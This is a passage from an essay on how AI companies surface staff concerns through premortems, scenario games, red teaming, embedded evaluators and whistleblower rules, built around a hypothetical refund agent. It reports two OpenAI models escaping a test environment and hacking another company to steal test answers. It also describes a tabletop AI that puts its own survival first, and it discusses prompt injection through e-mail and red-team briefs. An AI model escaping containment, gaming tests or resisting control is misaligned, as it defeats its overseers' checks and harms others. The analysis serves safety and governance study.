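Teams can use both without waiting for that study. Past incidents can show a team failures it would not imagine by itself. Washburn and colleagues, for example, drew common pitfalls from their 155 postmortems. In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues suggest adding existing lists of risks to a premortem, because the exercise alone can't guarantee that a team has thought of everything. Their team of six was designing a tablet to connect beginners in rural areas to computer tutors. In about an hour and a half, it held two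 premortems and listed 30 failures, including a borrower crushing the tablet by returning it through a library's drop box. Of the 33 remedies, 15 were new to everyone. A general list of software risks probably wouldn't include the drop box, but it might well have included problems the team missed.

Reports of past incidents have gaps too. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, which compares failed engineering projects with accidents, found inadequate procedures far less often in the projects. One likely reason is that accident investigators look more thoroughly. A team that imagines only failures from past reports will miss whatever the investigators missed, and it may stop looking for anything new. It would make sense for members to write down their own reasons for an imagined failure before reading the incident reports.

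A premortem can also help a team look back more accurately. In a 2025 survey, Fischhoff concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct what they used to think might. A dated premortem list helps with this because it records what the team feared before the launch, so nobody has to rely on memory. The private sheets also show how many people had the same worry, which Bettin and colleagues found out by asking for a show of hands whenever someone read out a failure.

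If the refund loop then cost a customer money, the release team could check the sheets before anyone claimed to have predicted it. If nobody had written anything about two copies of the agent, the loop was a real surprise, and the next premortem should start with how agents behave towards each other. If three people had written it down and the team had done nothing, spending another hour imagining failures would do little to fix the problem. The sheets would also leave out any worry that someone was afraid to write down, so the reviewers would still have to ask people in private and promise, believably, that answering would not harm them.

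## What scenario exercises and red teaming add in AI development

AI companies and the organisations around them hold many exercises about the future. Those on the public record mostly concern how the world would cope with advanced AI, and in very few does a team look for faults in its own plan. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that the companies were planning for the aftermath of a disaster. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which summarises that report, senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn against them. The disaster they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that knocks out services such as banking or the internet.

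A drill like this may show executives that nobody has decided who speaks to regulators. But executives can finish the drill without asking which release made the disaster possible, the question a premortem would start with.

### What people do and what they recommend

No AI developer seems to have published an account of a premortem on one of its own releases, but recommendations are easier to find. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) lists premortems among the practices the institute proposed to a US government commission on AI and national security. *Rehearsing the Future* argues for tabletop exercises on AI risk because they build a "muscle memory" that written strategies can't, and because startups and non-profits can run them, not just armies. Neither publication is evidence that developers have taken the advice.

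The best-documented premortem on AI comes from people who don't build it. In *Imagining failure to attain success*, the Washington think tank Brookings describes how its task force on AI and education organised its research around an imagined failure of the technology in schools. Brookings argues that nobody can dismiss a concern with "that could never happen", because everyone has already assumed that the failure happened. Klein's account leaves out this advantage. Brookings also says that the method makes honest dialogue safer, but offers no data. Task force members were examining other people's products, so they probably had less to lose by criticising them than an engineer with a launch date would.

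Experts from several fields did something similar in June 2026, at the first retreat of a new lab at Stanford's Hoover Institution. They wrote "what if" questions, such as what would happen if non-state groups had large numbers of unmanned weapons, and listed assumptions that might be limiting their view. One participant doubted that the United States and China are in an AI "race", saying there is no finish line. Stanford University's *New Stanford lab asks, what could catch us off guard?* reports other challenges to common assumptions, but no disclosures by participants about their own projects. The lab planned crisis exercises for technology executives later in the year.

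At the retreat, Amy Zegart, one of the lab's founders, recalled that the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked Washington and Wall Street with a cheap, powerful model in January 2025, although computer scientists at Stanford had seen China's progress coming for months. At the same retreat, Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser at the time of the September 2001 attacks, named three failures behind them: officials had not imagined people flying airliners into buildings, agencies had not shared what they knew, and nobody had a plan for the day after. Scenario exercises address the lack of imagination, and tabletop exercises address the lack of a plan. Whether either kind of exercise gets people to share what they know depends a good deal on who takes part and what the organisers ask.

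### Playing out a race to advanced AI

The most thoroughly described exercise of this kind is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, explain how it works:

1. The players form four teams, two of them governments and two technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) gives China, the United States, OpenAI and DeepSeek as typical examples.
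2. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can make up freely, and decides where to put its research effort. The research follows a "technology tree", a chart the designers drew up in advance to show which advances depend on which.
3. All the teams commit themselves without knowing what the others have chosen.
4. The facilitator works out the results of everyone's choices at once, and adjusts each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber strength. The next turn starts from there.

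A full game takes four or five hours. Its makers have tried hard to shorten it, and told Axios that a much shorter version doesn't work. They also find that people learn more from playing in person than online.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. A specialist led a structured procedure to collect the reflections of the three senior facilitators. In the games, the facilitators had seen races between teams destabilise the world, international agreements emerge and come under strain, and unexpected crises completely change the situation.

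These observations are useful for understanding the game, but they are weaker evidence about the real world. The designers built the game around a race and meant it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so harmful races were the expected result. The facilitators' recollections also can't show whether any player revealed something about their own work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say a separate evaluation of the game's effect on participants will follow.

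Playing a role could make it easier to disclose a safety concern. Suppose someone who works at an AI company plays a rival company and announces, "We're behind, so we'll skip the second round of safety tests." The player may be guessing or may have seen this happen at work. The other participants cannot tell which, and this protects the player but leaves them with nothing they can rely on. A facilitator could ask players privately afterwards which of their moves came from experience.

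Some games are better suited to this than others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification by Elizabeth Bartels, in which "system exploration" games are used to draw out experts' understanding of a problem, while other types are used to compare conditions, look for new options or judge players' choices. They place Intelligence Rising closer to a teaching game. They also describe a much simpler format, the decision game, in which a facilitator presents a situation, asks people what they would do, and then questions them about their reasons. It takes an hour or two and works well online. For a release team, an hour of these questions would probably reveal more than an afternoon of role-playing as China.

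### When the scenario fixes the facts

Other exercises leave the players less freedom. RAND, the American research organisation, runs "Day After AGI" exercises in which people play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They receive a scenario describing an immediate crisis that also signals larger changes. Simulated staff present options, and the players recommend one. The players are practising government decisions and do not have to defend a product.

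The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, built a tabletop exercise on AI 2027, its scenario of very rapid AI progress. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes playing it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. The dozen players' roles included a US president, a chief of staff and a single representative of the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity whenever the two conflicted.

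The players were free to choose their actions, but the scenario set how fast the AI's abilities grew. This makes sense for an exercise about how people might handle very fast progress, though players who privately think the pace is wrong cannot express that through their actions in the game. The AI Futures Project offers to run the exercise for other groups. A developer's staff might learn from it how a crisis could unfold and still not hear one another's doubts about the model they are about to release.

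### Seven grids for the refund agent

Harm-anticipation methods examine a particular product. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers one that teams can use before they build anything. It attributes the failure of many AI products to tasks that demand better performance than the model can realistically deliver. For example, a rough transcript is useful for a voicemail but not for a court case.

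The method consists of seven three-by-three grids. A team discusses two questions about its idea and places the idea in a square, whose colour shows how risky that combination of answers is. The three main grids cover whether the product will perform well enough, whether it will perform equally well for different groups of people, and how much harm its errors will do. The other four help the team answer those questions. If the idea lands in a red square, the team can change it or drop it.

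Applied to the refund agent, the grids might go like this.

| Grid | What the team compares | What a member might mention |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance | How well the agent will probably do, and how well it must do to be useful | The agent's scores come from tests that differ from live use. |
| Cost of errors | How often it will go wrong, and how serious that will be | The first large customer will let it pay refunds without approval. |
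| Missing information | What the agent can't observe, and how much that matters | It can't tell whether it is dealing with another agent. |
| Expectation of errors | How often errors will occur, and how many the task can tolerate | Trial users rarely checked what the agent had done. |
| Detecting and fixing errors | How easy errors are to spot, and how much work they take to put right | Nobody is on duty at weekends to reverse a payment. |

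The questions give people a reason to state facts that seem too ordinary to raise as concerns. The support specialist could contribute to two of the grids without accusing anyone or imagining a disaster. The question about what the agent can't observe might even lead somebody to the refund loop.

The grids would be less likely to reveal the danger of a stranger's e-mail. Saxena and colleagues wanted to understand products that do harm when people use them as intended, so they left deliberate misuse out of the cases they studied. A team that relied on the grids alone could fill in all seven without considering an attacker. The team does have to say how well the agent will really perform, which gives the evaluation engineer a chance to speak up, but the engineer can still cite the official test score and say no more.

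The researchers based the grids on 774 cases: 261 cases of harm (condensed from 478 reports), 64 widely used applications and 449 case studies from industry. A team of five labelled the causes of failure and reduced them to seven factors through weekly discussions over a year. They knew how each case had ended, so hindsight may have made some causes look more obvious than they were. About 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers gave feedback.

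In what they call a preliminary assessment, the researchers applied the method to six case studies and found that it could identify important risk factors. This shows that the grids can describe a problem, but not that six colleagues with different facts and interests would share those facts. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test this by giving members separate facts about a product, as in a hidden profile, and counting how many they mention with the grids and how many with a premortem.

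Developers may need prompts like these more than they need help imagining harm. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on existing AI models and surveyed 86. Developers were generally well aware of possible failures but often responded inadequately, especially while preparing a project and choosing a model. Many lacked concrete guidelines. Developers who already know that models leak data or give biased answers gain little from identifying those risks again in a workshop.

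### Why a good story seems likely

A detailed scenario tends to seem more probable than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable. In symbols,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

because A and B can happen together only when B happens. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a conference of professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for the break with an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and the longer story seemed over three times as likely.

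AI scenarios are prone to the same error because they usually have many steps. If a story has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. People who have just spent an afternoon acting out all five steps may well estimate a much higher chance.

In research published in 2005, Philip Tetlock found that detailed scenarios can lead even experts to overestimate probabilities. After specialists worked through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, the probabilities they gave for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their estimates more than the others, apparently because they could see how almost any scenario might come true.

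Scenario planners address this by using several scenarios. The method owes much of its fame to Shell, which had considered a supply shock before the 1973 oil crisis and coped better than its rivals. That is one success, and nobody knows how many companies planned for shocks that never came. Experiments give more modest support. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios, which is an improvement for people who are usually overconfident.

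Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran three field experiments with transport planners, who judged long-term investments before and after using scenarios. Using scenarios did not change the planners' confidence overall. Their opinion of an investment rose if it did well in the scenario they had read and fell if it did badly. Planners who had used several scenarios tended to prefer investments that kept their options open.

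On this evidence, a single vivid scenario is a risky basis for deciding where to spend a safety budget. A release team that spends a day imagining the theft of the company's model will probably think theft more likely than before, even if nobody learned anything about theft. None of these experiments measured whether scenarios prompt people to share doubts or facts they had kept to themselves.

### When someone else writes the story

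A ready-made scenario can also lead people away from what they know. The clearest evidence is a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, in which people estimated how often different causes keep a car from starting. They saw a diagram that grouped the causes under headings such as the battery and the fuel system, with a last heading for everything else. They attributed about 8 per cent of failures to "everything else".

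Other people saw the same diagram without three of the main headings. If they had noticed the omissions, they would have counted those causes under "everything else", raising it to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. They surely knew that cars have starter motors and ignition systems, but the diagram looked complete, so the missing parts didn't come to mind.

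A scenario exercise has no set place for concerns outside its story. Suppose a consultant writes the release team a tabletop exercise in which criminals break into the company's servers. The security specialist will talk most of the time. The infrastructure engineer might mention the persistent logins if the story happens to involve customers' accounts, but nobody will have a reason to bring up leaked test data. After two hours of serious safety work, the team may feel that it has covered the subject.

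Outsiders' scenarios can also help people voice a concern. A consultant who has seen other companies train on their own tests by accident might put that into the story. The evaluation engineer would then only have to say, "That could have happened here." This is easier than raising the subject alone, but it depends on the consultant guessing correctly.

To depend less on such guesses, members could write down their own reasons for failure first, as they might before reading incident reports. The facilitator could also stop halfway and ask, "What does this story get wrong about our system?" The infrastructure engineer would then have to describe how the logins really work. Correcting a consultant's mistake is routine for an engineer and much less risky than criticising a colleague's plan. Nobody seems to have tested either idea.

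### What the red team may attack

AI developers document red teaming more often than any of the other exercises, usually in the reports they publish with a new model. Red teaming tests how the model behaves, which a premortem can't do, so the result doesn't depend on what anyone in the company is willing to say.

For the same reason, red teaming may not reveal colleagues' doubts. Red teamers attack what the company gives them access to, and each time the company broadens their assignment, they can uncover different knowledge.

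| What the red team may attack | What it could find in the release example |
|---|---|
| The model by itself | Requests that make it break its rules |
| The agent as the company tests it | Little about the logins, because a script wipes them after each task |
| The agent as customers will use it | A stranger's e-mail reaching an agent that is logged in to a payment system |
| The tests and the pass mark | Test tasks that leaked into the training data |
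| The decision to release | No one available to reverse payments at weekends |

If the red team's brief covers only the model, a good result can weaken the engineer's position, because the product lead can now cite a clean red team report as well as the safety scores against what is still only a suspicion. But both results may depend on the artificial test setting, in which case the report adds much less reassurance than it appears to.

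If the red team's brief includes the tests, it would have to ask the people who ran them what could make the scores misleading. The evaluation engineer would then answer a direct question from someone whose job is to find faults, rather than volunteer an objection in front of the product lead who runs the launch. This protects the engineer only partly, because the product lead will probably be able to tell where the finding came from.

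Organisations are often reluctant to run exercises that could prove their plans wrong. In 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a very large war game in which Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic surveillance and sank much of the American fleet in an early surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and he gave up the command in protest. They had practical reasons, since thousands of troops were waiting to train. But after that the game could not show that the plan was wrong, and anyone on the American side who had privately doubted it had lost the best opportunity to say so.

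An AI company can avoid this by writing down, before the red team starts, which results would delay the release and who may challenge the pass mark. If the red team is asked only to "find ways to make the agent misbehave", the company will learn how the agent misbehaves but will need another way to find out about its employees' doubts.

### A language model in the premortem

A language model can produce thirty reasons for an imagined failure in seconds. *Adaptive Planning* (Veinott and Lehman, 2024) took a first step towards assessing how useful such lists are by comparing the reasons students and GPT-4 gave for the failure of the same plan. It was a qualitative case study of the reasons themselves and did not test how either list affects a team. Any result for GPT-4 would also be weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

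If asked why the refund agent failed, a current model would very likely mention hidden instructions in e-mails, because that danger is well known. It might also suggest checking whether the agent stays logged in between tasks. That would give the infrastructure engineer a reason to speak, which the original meeting never did. But unless someone had given it the records, the model would have no information about the jump in safety scores within two weeks or the worry of the engineer who noticed it.

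Klein objected in 2025 that having AI do a premortem would lose its social benefits. His original article said that people who describe a weakness nobody else has mentioned feel valued for their intelligence and experience, and that their colleagues learn from them. The exercise also tempers the "damn-the-torpedoes attitude" of people who are overinvested in a project, and makes the team quicker to notice early signs of trouble. If the product lead reads a model's list of possible failures alone, the team gets none of these benefits. The evaluation engineer also doesn't find out how the product lead reacts to bad news, which might make it easier to speak up next time.

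The objection is strong if the model replaces the team, but weaker if it collects what the team knows. Each member could tell the model privately what worries them and which facts about the release they think others may lack. The model could then remove names, reword the entries so that nobody recognises a colleague's style, and group related facts. It might well be better than people at grouping them. In the HiddenBench tests, a single model that had all the facts did far better than groups of models that had to pool them. This result favours giving one model everybody's notes over giving each person an AI assistant and having the assistants share information.

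Anonymity has limits in a team of six. If only one person runs the evaluations, colleagues will know who wrote "the test tasks may have leaked into the training data", however the model rewords it. The company may also keep a record of what people typed, and employees who suspect this will write only what they would have said in the meeting. An outside service that deletes the originals would help if employees believed it deleted them.

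The model could hide the engineer's warning among reasons of its own, but hiding it well also makes it easier to dismiss. Suppose the six members submit one worry each and the model adds eighteen. A product lead who can't tell them apart should assume that only one entry in four comes from somebody who works on the agent, and may treat the leak as another of the model's ideas. It would make more sense to keep the two lists separate and tell the product lead which is which, even though this gives the engineer less cover.

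The order also matters. As with the diagram of the car, people who see the model's thirty reasons first may find the list thorough and add nothing. If members write first, the model can fill gaps afterwards, and people can still read out any reason they are willing to put their name to. Those who speak would keep the benefits Klein values, and the rest would at least have written their worries down.

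## Whether a concern raised in an AI company changes the decision

Suppose the evaluation engineer does write "the test tasks may have leaked into the training data", and the product lead copies it onto the whiteboard. The launch is still scheduled for Monday. Several more things have to happen before the note can change the plan, and a premortem helps with only the first few.

### From the whiteboard to the launch

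| Step | What it means for the suspected leak | What a premortem contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Someone writes the suspicion down in words that a colleague could check, and not as "data quality" | A great deal |
| Given an owner | A named person has the time and access to compare the test tasks with the training data | Something, if the team assigns remedies before it leaves the room |
| Answered | The owner reports what the comparison found, and the engineer sees the result | Only a date for bringing back the list |
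| Escalated | If the product lead dismisses the result, the engineer can take it to someone with no stake in Monday's launch | Nothing |
| Able to delay release | Someone has the authority to postpone the launch and is prepared to use it | Nothing |

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the later steps matter. Suppose the leak is real and the release should be delayed. In an ordinary meeting, the concern has a 50 per cent chance of being recorded. If it is recorded, it has an 80 per cent chance of getting an owner, then a 75 per cent chance of getting a proper answer, a 50 per cent chance of reaching someone senior and a 30 per cent chance of persuading that person to delay. Multiplying these gives a 4.5 per cent chance that the concern delays the release.

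A premortem that raises the first figure to 90 per cent raises the result to 8.1 per cent. If the company keeps its ordinary meeting but makes senior people much more willing to delay, raising the last figure to 80 per cent, the result is 12 per cent. Doing both gives almost 22 per cent. A premortem therefore helps much more in a company that already acts on warnings. OpenAI failed at the last step with its flattering update, because it heard its testers' unease and launched anyway.

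Much also depends on what happens if nobody has answered the concern by Monday. In most companies the launch presumably goes ahead, so the engineer has to win the argument before then. If the launch has to wait for an answer, the product lead has a reason to get the comparison done by Friday.

### What the companies promise

AI companies don't publish records of their release meetings, but some publish their policies on raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares these policies at nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, mostly from international standards on whistleblowing.

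| What the institute scored | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report, and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Record-keeping and checks on the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

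DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 or less overall.

The leading companies score well on collecting concerns but badly on dealing with them. Only OpenAI got full marks for confirming receipt of a report within seven days and for giving feedback within three months. All nine companies scored zero both for keeping an audit trail and for measuring whether the system works. The institute also gives a zero when it has no information, so a company with that score may keep good but undisclosed records, which outsiders can't check.

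A premortem is also best at collecting concerns. Adding one to a policy like these gives a company another way to hear them but doesn't improve how it responds.

Some of the provisions would suit the evaluation engineer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all protect people who report in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong, so the engineer wouldn't need proof. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might breach its safety framework, which is easier than accusing someone.

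OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since 2024. OpenAI (2026) says that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that some may go to the audit committee of its board. This process seems too formal for a doubt about test data. An engineer who wants a colleague to rerun a comparison is unlikely to involve the legal department, and may not think of the problem as a violation. Most concerns that a release team leaves unspoken are probably too minor for the hotline but still too awkward to raise in a meeting.

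### Who can stop a release

At several companies, the people who want to launch can overrule those who want to wait. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews serious risks. The institute's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement, and they found that Meta's framework gives the company's board no power over such decisions. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its framework, but the company has replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

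The engineer's problem is that an executive may be able to overrule the safety committee without giving a reason that anyone else can examine. Overruling the committee isn't wrong in itself, because somebody has to make the final decision and the committee can be mistaken or too cautious.

The clearest recent case of an AI company stopping work followed an accident. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment in July and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company could evidently stop when it wanted to. The public accounts don't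 mention anyone there doubting beforehand that the test environment was secure.

Outside evaluators might get a concern heard even when a product lead is reluctant to act on it. Until recently, though, they mostly tested models for a few weeks before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests finished only after many of its teams were using the model, by which time a delay would have disrupted those teams' work as well as the launch.

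In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had been working inside the company with access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

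An embedded evaluator, like a red team with a broad brief, could question the engineer directly, and the product lead doesn't write the evaluator's annual review. This helps with escalation but doesn't give anyone the power to delay a release, because a critical report can appear after the release has gone ahead. The arrangements are only weeks old, so it is too early to know whether employees will confide in these evaluators.

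### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of the most advanced AI developers when they tell the authorities about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Company policies are weakest on this kind of follow-up. Illinois's SB 315 has very similar provisions and also requires independent audits.

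These laws would do little to protect someone who raised a concern about the refund agent. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A few hundred mistaken refunds fall far below that threshold. The act covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That might include the evaluation engineer, but not the salesperson who knows about the public inbox. General whistleblower law may protect the salesperson, but usually only for reporting something illegal.

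There is still no federal law specifically for AI. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI industry whistleblowers, describes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as proposed.

### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 many people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, which put about $2 million at risk, 85 per cent of his family's net worth. That June, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. AI for Less Suffering lists the letter's four demands, which the companies have met unevenly.

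| Demand in June 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that stop people criticising the company over risks | Anthropic renounced them in severance agreements in July 2024. OpenAI says it has only a few, which bind both sides. Meta is enforcing one against a former director, who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. |
| An internal reporting process that is verifiably anonymous | California requires an anonymous channel. Only Anthropic got full marks from the Future of Life Institute for letting investigators and anonymous reporters talk securely in both directions. |
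| Freedom to criticise to regulators and the public | State laws protect some reports to regulators. Employees of several companies criticise the industry openly. |
| No retaliation against people who disclose confidential risks publicly after other routes fail | Google got full marks from the institute for protecting such disclosures, OpenAI half marks, and Anthropic and Meta zero. |

Employees of AI companies are no longer gagged, but some still have reasons to be wary of raising concerns. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and email, and used it to work out who could have leaked information to the press. Tracing leaks to journalists is different from tracing internal complaints, but the security team is also one of the four teams that handle complaints, so an engineer considering the anonymous hotline might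 well remember the report.

Individual disputes are hard to interpret from outside. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned product feature, and gave an unrelated reason. A Google DeepMind engineer claims that the company sacked him for protesting against its military work. Google denies his claim. Colleagues who see only the objection and the departure may conclude that one led to the other, even if the company is telling the truth.

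AIWI also reports that in all six of its named cases, the person tried internal channels first and the company changed something afterwards. This doesn't show that speaking up usually works, because AIWI picked its 22 cases, six named and 16 anonymous, from more than 70. The named ones include some of the best-known whistleblowers in technology, such as Frances Haugen of Facebook. Someone whose warning had no visible effect is unlikely to be included in such a list.

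A survey would be better evidence, and AIWI and Coventry University are running an anonymous one at six AI developers, with questions about what stops people from speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. They don't appear to have published results. The Future of Life Institute's suggested standard is that at least 70 per cent of a company's staff should agree with "I can raise safety concerns without fear" in an anonymised survey. No leading developer seems to have published such a figure.

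### Concerns that nobody is hiding

On 28 July 2026, employees of the main AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow the automated development of AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement had 1,134 signatures that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, according to the copy of the list akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes an endorsement from OpenAI itself.

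Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, one of the signers, resigned from Anthropic, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

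A premortem is hardly needed to find worries like these. Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger but disagree about whether to keep working at the company. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the people who signed in July disagree too. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, one Anthropic manager says there is nothing to lose from slowing down collectively, while another employee there doesn't think the present pace is dangerous. An OpenAI engineer wants to avoid slowing down while competitors advance.

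Suppose everyone at four companies agrees that racing carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The chance would fall to 9 per cent if one company stopped alone, and to 2 per cent if all four stopped. An exercise that gets every employee to say "10 per cent" leaves each company with the same choice as before, because the companies still have no way to stop together.

Stating the worry openly can still help people coordinate a slowdown. A Google engineer commented that coordination becomes possible once people in the different companies, and in China and the United States, can see that the others also want to slow down. Each of them may have wanted this for years without knowing how many others did. Similarly, when four people write down the same worry in a premortem, they learn that they share it.

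A general fear can also be much safer to express than a particular one. Signing a statement beside the chief executive probably carries little risk at work, though 267 of the 1,134 signers stayed anonymous, for reasons that may have nothing to do with their employers. Opposing a decision the company is about to make is harder. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes another letter, in which nearly a thousand employees did so by urging the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time for work that Anthropic had refused to do on the Pentagon's terms.

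The evaluation engineer could sign both letters and still say nothing about the test data. Thousands of people share the fear that AI will escape human control, and nobody in the release meeting would take it personally. But "our safety scores may be wrong" is about one team's work and one launch date. Speaking openly in public about extinction is therefore poor evidence that people in the same company speak openly about Monday's release, and a premortem would uncover more concerns about the release than about extinction.

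### Whether to write it down

One argument for keeping premortems off the record comes from the Pentagon. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) warmly recommends the method. From 2002 to 2007, Miller led an outside red team that reviewed US military concepts, and during that time learned the method from Paul Van Riper, the general who gave up his command in the Millennium Challenge war game. In about two dozen reviews, the team and the officials who requested them always learned something new from the premortem.

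They nevertheless ran premortems "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". They feared that a rival within government would tell the defence secretary that a strategy must be bad if people had found a dozen major problems with it in an hour. They also feared that the plan would lose support if word leaked to the press or Congress that a premortem had even taken place. A list of possible failures makes any plan look bad, and people will write less if they expect their words to appear in a newspaper.

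AI companies have the same worries, and several are also being sued. In November 2026 four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the non-profits rely partly on the companies' own acknowledgements that their technology could destroy humanity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. The day after the filing, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

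A premortem list could look worse in court than an interview, because the exercise requires people to describe the failure as if it had already happened. "The agent gave away our customers' money because we never tested it logged in" reads like a confession, even if someone wrote it six months before anything went wrong. A company lawyer could reasonably advise the product lead to erase the list.

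But the warnings quoted in reports of the lawsuit were public, so keeping no record of internal meetings would not have removed them. Wiping a whiteboard also doesn't remove what the six people in the room know, and lawyers can question them. If the company checked for leaked test data and found none, it will want to be able to prove it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty lawsuits that accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image before public safety in connection with a school shooting in Canada. In a dispute like that, a dated note of what leaders knew and why they decided as they did could help either side, depending on how good their reasons were.

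Miller and Rosenblum also had a different goal from the evaluation engineer. They wanted officials to learn about a plan's weaknesses, which officials can do by listening. The engineer needs the product lead to answer. Without a record, the product lead can forget the concern or remember it as milder, and the team can't bring the list back in three months or check it after an incident.

A company could keep the discussion private and still record what it did about the concerns. The record need not include who said what or every far-fetched reason raised. For each concern the team considers serious, it would list the concern, its owner, the check, the result and the decision, with dates. Its heading should state plainly that the failures are imagined. Leaving out the names of people who raised concerns only partly protects an engineer in a team of six, but it stops a rival from searching the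 file for one person's doubts.

The company has to decide in advance who may read people's sheets and how long it will keep them, and people should know this before they write anything. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it can't lawfully destroy relevant documents, so it may be unable to keep a promise to shred everyone's sheets.

### Exercises as cover

A cynical product lead could hold a premortem on Friday, add a line to the user manual, launch on Monday and tell everyone that the team had examined the risks thoroughly. The evaluation engineer would be worse off than without the meeting, because the company could say that everyone had a chance to object.

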